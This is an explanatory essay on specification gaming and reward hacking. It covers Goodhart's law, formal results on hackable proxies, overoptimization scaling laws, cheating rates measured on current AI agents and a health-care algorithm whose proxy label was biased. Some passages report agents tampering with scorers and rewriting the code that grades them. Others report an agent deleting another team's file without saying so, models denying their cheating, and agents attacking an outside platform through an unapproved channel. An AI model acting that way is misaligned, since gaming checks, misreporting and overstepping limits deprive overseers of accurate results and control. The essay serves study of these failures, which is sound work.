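# Connecting AI evaluation metrics to real-world consequences to reduce specification gaming

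## What a metric stands for and how it can be gamed

Developers use numbers to train and judge AI systems. For example, they might measure an image classifier by its share of correct labels, a game-playing program by its win rate, and a customer-service assistant by the share of its conversations that end without a complaint. A number computed from observations and used in this way is a *metric*. People usually want an *outcome* rather than the number itself. An outcome is a real-world result of the system's work, such as a fault that stays fixed. When the outcome is harder, slower or more expensive to observe than the metric, the metric used in its place is a *proxy*.

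Proxies often work well in machine learning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of image classification, where minimizing labeling errors on a fixed set of training images has proved a good enough proxy for classifying any image correctly. Problems arise when a system can raise the metric without improving the outcome, or while harming it. *Specification gaming* is the general term for satisfying the stated criterion without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming directed at a reward or score, in training or in evaluation. A system can do either without intending to cheat.

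### An invented example

In this made-up example, with invented figures, a software company scores its AI support assistant on tickets closed without a further message from the customer, but wants problems to still be fixed after 30 days. The company tries two versions of the assistant on comparable batches of 1,000 tickets. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every lasting fix belongs to a closed ticket.

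| | Version A | Version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed (metric) | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Problems still fixed after 30 days (outcome) | 540 | 480 | −60 |
| Tickets closed, problem not fixed | 60 | 320 | +260 |
| Lasting fixes as a share of closed tickets | 90% | 60% | −30 points |

Version B is a third better on the metric but worse on the outcome by 60 customers in every thousand. It might achieve the better score by recommending a restart that clears the symptom for a day, or by answering at such length that people give up. It might also stop asking "did that work?", because a reply would count against the score.

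The metric described version A adequately, since nine in ten of its closed tickets were fixed. A manager who applied that ratio to version B would expect 720 lasting fixes from its 800 closed tickets, but would get 480.

### How a score shapes a system

A machine learning system has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Rudner and Toner describe training as tweaking these parameters little by little so that the system does better on a formula its designers wrote. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the formula is a reward, a number the system receives after it acts. Training changes the parameters so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely.

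Suppose the support assistant gets a reward of 1 for each ticket that closes without a further message and 0 otherwise. Over thousands of tickets, it writes many slightly different replies. Some happen to leave out "did that work?", and their tickets close a little more often, so training makes such replies more common. Nobody has to think of this trick beforehand. Training doesn't measure what happened on day 30, so a reply that solves the problem receives the same reward as one that leaves the customer too exhausted to write back.

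For many tasks, nobody can write a sensible formula for the reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead bases the reward on people's ratings of outputs. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Rudner and Toner cite an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way. People watched two videos at a time and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and a few hundred of these judgements were enough.

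Training a reward model on human ratings is useful because people can often recognise a good result that they could not define. But the reward model stands in for the raters, and their judgement stands in for the outcome. Someone rating a support reply can tell whether it sounds competent, but not whether the fault will come back in three weeks.

Choosing between models by their score on a metric can also encourage gaming. A company that tries twenty versions of its assistant and ships the one with the most closed tickets is selecting for whatever raises that count, even if it never uses the count as a reward in training.

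### Where the idea came from

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit, based partly on an apparently stable statistical relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate that relationship, which broke down within a couple of years. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits the first reference to what became Goodhart's law to a paper he gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). In the wording that Goodhart (2006) used, the law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

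In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, Goodhart called his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships it described anyway, but he was struck that in most countries the breakdown looked worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had targeted. He also noted that the authorities have a motive to show that they have met a target, and may look away when they notice someone manipulating it. The same applies to a company whose closed-ticket count is rising. The popular version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

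Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached much the same conclusion in the same years by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. In another, police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

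Goodhart's law is about the metric becoming less informative, as when the share of closed tickets that were actually fixed fell from 90% to 60% in the support example. Campbell was equally concerned with the work itself getting worse, as it did when fixes fell from 540 to 480. A metric can become less informative without the work getting worse. For example, a version that closed 800 tickets and fixed 560 would have a less trustworthy metric but happier customers.

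*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates reward hacking in machine learning with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot's designer notices that it uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have general causes and should not be treated as isolated mistakes by careless designers. They expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex. Formal work on proxies has since given this view a mathematical basis.

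*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, draws on around 60 collected examples. In its opening example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is difficult, the arm flipped it upside down where it lay. This raised the bottom face enough to earn the reward.

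Krakovna and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm did its job here by finding an efficient way to get what the formula rewarded. The mistake was in the formula. With a correct specification, the same inventiveness produced the unexpected move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in 2016. When the formula is wrong, a better algorithm can make things worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

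### From action to outcome

Between what a system does and what people want from it there are several steps. For the support assistant they run like this:

> **Action:** the assistant sends a reply → **Observation:** the ticket system records no further message → **Metric:** the ticket counts as closed → **Outcome:** the problem is still fixed after 30 days

The last arrow differs from the others because closing a ticket doesn't fix the fault. The reply either fixes it or doesn't, and the company infers from the closure that it did. Specification gaming exploits that inference, and it can do so at more than one point.

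Sometimes the metric leaves out part of what people want. The Lego reward covered height but ignored orientation. Krakovna and colleagues note that to fix it, the designer would also have to require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the red block line up with the blue one, and that it is easy to forget one such condition. The closed-ticket count leaves out whether the fixes last. Rudner and Toner describe a CV-screening tool that Amazon built to give strong candidates high ratings. Amazon trained it on the CVs of people it had already hired, so the tool gave high ratings to candidates who resembled them and marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to discover this. Rudner and Toner worry more about such omissions than about the comic failures of simulated robots, because people usually notice a simulated robot's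 trick before anyone deploys it.

A metric can also cover the right thing but rely on incomplete observations. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. In a real case from RLHF, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be holding it. In the support example, a customer's silence is incomplete evidence because customers stop sending messages when they are satisfied, but also when they have given up, phoned the helpline or moved to a competitor.

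The system can also *tamper*, which means changing the instrument, record or person that reports an outcome instead of changing the outcome. A reward has to be computed somewhere physical, such as in a sensor, a chip or a person's head, and a system that acts in the world may be able to interfere there. An assistant with write access to the ticket database could mark its own tickets closed. It could also pressure the customer by warning that any further message will send the case to the back of the queue. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a traffic-routing system that nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. That example was speculative, but researchers have since caught language models rewriting the code that scores them.

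These kinds of failure can overlap. A robot that shuts its eyes, for example, has both exploited a partial view and disabled an instrument. Telling them apart is still useful because they need different repairs. An omission calls for a better formula, and a blind spot calls for more or different observations. Neither repair helps much against tampering as long as the new data come through a channel the system can still influence.

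### What it means to connect a metric to consequences

People can use measured outcomes in three ways, and the same 30-day check on a support ticket can serve any of them.

*Validating* a metric means measuring both the metric and the outcome on the same cases to check whether higher scores go with better results. The support company would follow up closed tickets from both versions and find that the ranking reverses. If it had checked only version A, the metric would have passed with 90%. Validation therefore holds only for the systems and conditions tested, and a version trained heavily on the metric is a new condition.

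*Training on outcomes* means making the reward itself depend on the 30-day result. The assistant would then lose no reward by asking "Did that work?" But each reward arrives a month late, many outcomes are too expensive to check in every case, and the company's record of the outcome becomes the new target. Amodei and colleagues discuss reducing the expense by checking the true objective in a small fraction of cases and letting the system learn which easily checked signals predict it, and under what conditions. Their cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and that looking for visible dirt is easier but less accurate.

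*Auditing with outcomes* does not change the reward. The company picks closed tickets at random, checks 30 days later whether the fixes lasted, and keeps the results out of training. A hundred tickets from each version would show roughly 90 lasting fixes against 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An audit helps only if somebody acts on it, and it stays informative only while nobody trains on its results and nobody's bonus depends on them.

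The company can't observe the outcome directly. It learns whether a problem is still fixed from a survey, a phone call or an error log, and each of these is another observation with its own gaps. The survey misses customers who have left. A clean log may mean that the fault is gone, or that the customer has stopped using the feature. The 30-day limit is also a choice, and a fix that fails on day 45 still counts as a success. Amodei and colleagues write that, in theory, some reward defined purely on a system's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. However, they add that this reward often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it in practice.

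A company can therefore narrow the gap between metric and outcome but cannot close it, so it is more useful to compare measurements with each other than with a perfect one. If someone with no stake in the score calls customers on day 30, they will still miss those who never pick up, but they will find cases where a restart cleared the symptom for only a day, which are recorded as fixes in the closed-ticket count.

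## How optimising a metric produces reward hacking

The support company found that nine in ten of version A's closed tickets were real fixes. That ratio describes version A, which optimisation then replaced with an assistant that behaves differently. A search for more closed tickets keeps any change that raises the count, whether it improves repairs or discourages customers from replying. Discouraging replies was rare in version A's tickets, so it had hardly affected the ratio, but the search makes it common.

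### Four ways the relation breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the relation between a metric and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose the company tries twenty versions of its assistant, and each version's closed-ticket count equals the number of problems it fixes plus a random amount. A public holiday, for instance, keeps customers from writing back whether or not the fault is gone. The version with the most closures probably fixes more problems than average, but it has probably been lucky too. If fixes and noise both follow a bell curve, the version's expected lead in fixes is its lead in closures multiplied by

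> Var(fixes) / (Var(fixes) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a version that closes 60 more tickets than average should fix about 30 more problems. If the noise has three times the variance of the fixes, it should fix only 15 more.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the mechanisms because it affects every inexact metric. It may also be the easiest to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests using Bayesian statistics to discount a high score according to how noisy the metric is. This noise makes the winning version disappointing but doesn't explain version B, since with noise alone, more closures would still mean more fixes on average.

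That reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the metric is wildly wrong. For example, a fault that blocks all incoming messages for one version of the assistant would give that version a perfect closure count. If such errors are common enough, the very highest scores come mostly from them. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal.

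*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relation between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Suppose chat can solve at most 700 of every 1,000 problems. Below 700 closures, an assistant can close more tickets by making better repairs, but one that closes 800 must have closed at least 100 without a fix. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. They also describe a related problem, model insufficiency, in which people fit a simple rule to a narrow range of data and miss something that matters only outside that range. The manager who applied version A's 90% to version B made this mistake, and more data from version A would not have prevented it.

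*Causal* failure happens when someone intervenes on the metric, or on something connected to it, without advancing the goal. In the support example, a lasting fix satisfies customers, and satisfied customers don't reply. Sending everyone a voucher would also satisfy customers, so closures would rise while the faults remained. The company could also hide the reply button, which would raise closures without fixing faults or satisfying customers.

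A metric and its goal can also share a cause. Simple faults are both quick to close and likely to stay fixed, so the company might send its assistant only simple faults. Closures and fixes would both go up. But closure was informative partly because it separated simple faults from difficult ones, so it would now be a worse predictor of which of the remaining faults will return. All of these failures can happen even when everyone understands the original relation correctly. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner uses a correct model of wind speed to place windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind.

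*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. A contractor paid for each closed ticket might split one complaint into three. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary scheme in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

The other agent can also be the AI system. An assistant can learn through trial and error to stop asking "did that work?" without understanding the metric. A more capable assistant could work out how the company scores tickets and look for a way to raise the score in a situation that never came up in training. Discounting the score for noise protects little against this, because the errors are no longer random.

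### When a proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could ever be completely safe to optimise. They work with *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's value, written J, is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Their definition concerns a pair of reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward, together with an environment and a set of policies. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

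> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Versions A and B fit the definition, since the switch raises closures and lowers fixes. If no two policies in the set meet this definition, the pair of rewards is *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one, although it can rank the two as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Designers can therefore safely leave some things out of a reward, but it isn't always obvious which ones.

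The main theorem is much less encouraging. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The policies must be stationary, so their action probabilities depend only on the current state. If the set of such policies being considered contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it.

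A reward is *non-trivial* if it doesn't give every policy the same value. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they put all the policies in the same order. A set of policies contains an open set if, for at least one policy in it, the set also includes every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The abstract gives a shorter version, in which two rewards can be unhackable over all policies only if one of them is constant, but this leaves out the case of two equivalent rewards.

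The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When a policy can change these frequencies slightly in every possible direction, some small change raises one such sum and lowers another unless both increase in exactly the same direction.

A small invented example shows why mixtures of actions matter. Suppose the support assistant can respond to a ticket in three ways, with these results for every 100 tickets:

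| Policy | Tickets closed | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always diagnose the fault | 80 | 70 |
| Always recommend a restart | 70 | 20 |
| Always apologise | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between diagnosing and apologising | 45 | 40 |

Ranking the first three policies by closures gives the same order as ranking them by fixes, so the pair is unhackable if only those policies are allowed. Allowing the coin toss as well makes it hackable, because switching from the coin toss to "always recommend a restart" raises closures from 45 to 70 but lowers fixes from 40 to 20.

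Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Limiting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not make such a proxy possible, because both kinds of set still contain an open set.

Two rewards are hackable if they order even one pair of policies differently, so the theorem doesn't show that hacking will be large, harmful or even likely. The loss may be tiny, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. In the table, the two rewards are hackable once the assistant can mix its actions, but an assistant trained until it reached the maximum number of closures would always diagnose the fault, which also produces the most fixes.

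The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a policy with excellent results that scores badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. In an experiment they cite, Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem gives a reason to check proxies, but experiments are needed to measure the damage.

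### How much optimisation a proxy can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes as a system optimises a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements.

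One of their two methods of optimisation was *best-of-n* selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score wins. A larger n means more optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, a number that is zero when the selected answers have the same probabilities as the starting model's answers and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed the curve

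> R(d) = d(α − βd).

The score is zero for the starting model. The constant α sets how quickly it rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions were accurate for values up to 60,000.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the curve gives:

| d | Number of answers to choose from | True score |
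|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers takes far more computation than choosing the best of six and produces a higher proxy score, but the true score is the same. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think the larger search was better. The last row is an extrapolation, since even 60,000 answers correspond to a d of only about 3.2.

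The peak falls at d = α/(2β), so a proxy with a smaller β can be optimised further before reaching it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues connect the curve to the four mechanisms, attributing some of the early gap between proxy and true score to regressional failure. They attribute most of the later decline in true score to extremal failure, as selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

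For reinforcement learning, they fitted a different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

Direct alignment methods train the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, but they are still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

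*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how far a company can optimise a model against a fixed set of ratings. It uses a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K). K should therefore grow roughly in line with log M, because a smaller K forgoes some of the achievable gain and a larger one risks over-optimising the proxy.

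The returns from extra data therefore diminish quickly. Ignoring the constants in the formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score across training-set sizes (M), compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two for that proxy. It clearly shows that the benefit of more data flattens out.

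The true reward in these experiments was itself a model's judgement, in some cases GPT-4's, so the curves don't measure the gap between what a rater likes and what happens afterwards, such as when a rater approves a fix that fails on day 20. The decline isn't always smooth. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. Gao and colleagues expected their curves not to cover adversarial failures, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, because their models weren't capable enough to do this. They warned that the pattern might not hold for models that were.

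### How often current systems cheat

Many current systems are *agents*, language models that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser over many steps. Developers increasingly train them with reinforcement learning on complex tasks such as writing software. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking during this training, and that evaluators also need to look for loopholes in their own tests.

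Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

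The tracker launched in December 2026. In the table, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself, and the other rates come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
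| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two Google models are almost 55 points apart, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Small differences near the top of the table deserve less weight. If each scenario had only one variant, 0.8% would be a single run in 125. Gray Swan (2026) said in its launch announcement that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them. It also does private evaluations for AI companies and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

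CheatBench, a test created by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced higher rates. It measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 does well and Grok badly on both tests, but the rate for Opus is almost three times as high on CheatBench. A company therefore can't assume that a model's cheating rate on one test will apply to the company's own tasks. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes control the problem.

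The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. It defines cheating as pursuing the goal by doing something the task forbids or something outside the task's scope. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When the institute questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

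It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. However, Gray Swan found the lowest cheating rates among some of the most capable models available. These findings are compatible, since a model may cheat rarely but skilfully. The rates also include only the cheating that evaluators detected.

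Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, the research nonprofit METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimates depend on how METR scores cheating. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, a model completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and about 63% if the evaluators drop the runs with cheating.

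Flaws in the tests are partly responsible for reward hacking. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight agent benchmarks in April 2026 and found that a system could score well without doing the intended work. The following month, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, which identifies eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. They also built BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for such flaws. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start, because current models sometimes find the loopholes without any training on the benchmark.

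Agents can also leave the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board.

### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

A support assistant that learns to close unsolved tickets is a nuisance, but the problem would be more serious if the same training also made it deceptive or willing to sabotage other work. Researchers call behaviour *misaligned* when it conflicts with what a system's developers intend. Several groups have tested whether learning to hack rewards makes a model more misaligned in general.

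In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model was hacking successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misalignment scores rose on all six of their evaluations. As a baseline, they trained on the same tasks while discouraging hacking, which helps separate the effect of hacking from that of coding practice. But the documents had already taught the model about reward hacking, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would cause the same rise in misalignment.

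Anthropic's "Hacker Opus" study followed in August 2026. According to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, the company's August research found that models that learn to cheat in training go on to develop more serious misalignment. Both the November and August studies found that hacking can spread, but they differ on how far.

Whether reinforcement learning produces reward hacking may depend on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The group suspects this is because Qwen 3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. When it trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised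 the habit much more readily than Qwen 3 did. A reassuring result from one family of models may therefore be a poor guide to how another will behave.

*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on examples of hacks that did only minor harm made it hack successfully far more often on tasks where the harm was serious. The paper's 8,993 artificial tasks vary in how harmful the available hack is and in whether anyone is overseeing the model. Human reviewers judged that 88% of the hackable tasks worked as intended, so some measurements are unreliable, but probably too few to explain a large increase.

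If misalignment spreads because the model comes to associate hacking with being a bad system, teaching it that hacking is acceptable might break the link. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded hacking. Control models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The documents did not prevent the misalignment that followed from hacking.

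## Choosing the consequence and testing the metric against it

A metric can be a poor guide even before anyone trains on it. It may measure the wrong thing, or nobody may have checked whether higher scores go with better results. A developer can look for both problems before training by writing down what outcome the metric is supposed to stand for and then measuring both on the same cases.

### Naming the outcome

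The written description should say what ought to happen, for whom, over what period, and who reports whether it did. It should also explain why the metric ought to track the outcome, and list behaviours that would raise one without the other. The support company's version might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the outcome? | The reported fault does not come back |
| Whose outcome is it? | The customer's |
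| Over what period? | 30 days after the ticket closes |
| Who reports it? | A caller with no stake in the number of closed tickets |
| Why should closures track it? | A customer whose problem is solved has no reason to write again |
| What would raise closures without more fixes? | Temporary restarts, exhausting replies, a hidden reply button |
| What would raise fixes without more closures? | Asking "did that work?", offering a follow-up check |

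Asking whose outcome it is can reveal a disagreement. The company's finance department may mainly want to spend less staff time on each ticket, while its customers want working software. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of education. People want it to prepare students for jobs, give them satisfying lives, make them curious and turn them into informed citizens. These goals are hard to measure and often conflict, so a single number such as a grade average correlates poorly with them. Manheim recommends settling such conflicts through structured discussion and compromise before choosing a metric. He thinks using a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

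With a one-day limit, the company would count restarts as fixes, but with a two-year limit, it would get the results long after replacing the assistant. When the outcome takes years, developers may need a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts it.

Who reports the data affects how far anyone can trust the result. Nutrition researchers can easily ask people what they eat, but the answers are inaccurate and easy to falsify. Manheim suggests measuring actual food intake or the micronutrients in people's bodies instead. He also advises designers to ask who could change the data, and whether the system rewards them for doing so.

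Writing down why the metric should track the outcome helps separate causes from correlations. In another of Manheim's examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning. If the teacher had written "interested students ask questions", the teacher could more easily have seen that rewarding questions doesn't create interest.

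Developers may forget to list behaviours that help people but hurt the score, which training will discourage.

Manheim wants metrics to be cheap, available, quick, simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt, but these aims often conflict, so no metric will be ideal in every respect. For instance, keeping a metric secret until the work is done makes it harder to game, but people may think it unfair to be judged on criteria they couldn't see. Combining several imperfect measures can reduce the problem, but makes the evaluation less simple. He also warns that people tend to collect whatever is easiest to measure, even if it is only superficially related to what they need to know.

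### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such algorithms are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one.

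The researchers studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, using a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's risk score with that patient's health and medical costs in the year the score was meant to predict. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The system prompted doctors to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile.

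At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so blood pressure readings and laboratory tests are a useful check. These also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

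The disparity came from the algorithm's *label*, the quantity it learned to predict, which was total medical spending in the coming year. Race was not an input. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicted spending perfectly would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

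A developer who validated the score against cost would have found little wrong with it, because at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Cost was also a defensible choice, since sicker people generally cost more, insurers already have the data, and the programme was partly meant to save money. A Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

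To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows who scored in the top 3% under each label.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
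| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, while the group's share of all costs fell by only 4.4 percentage points. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

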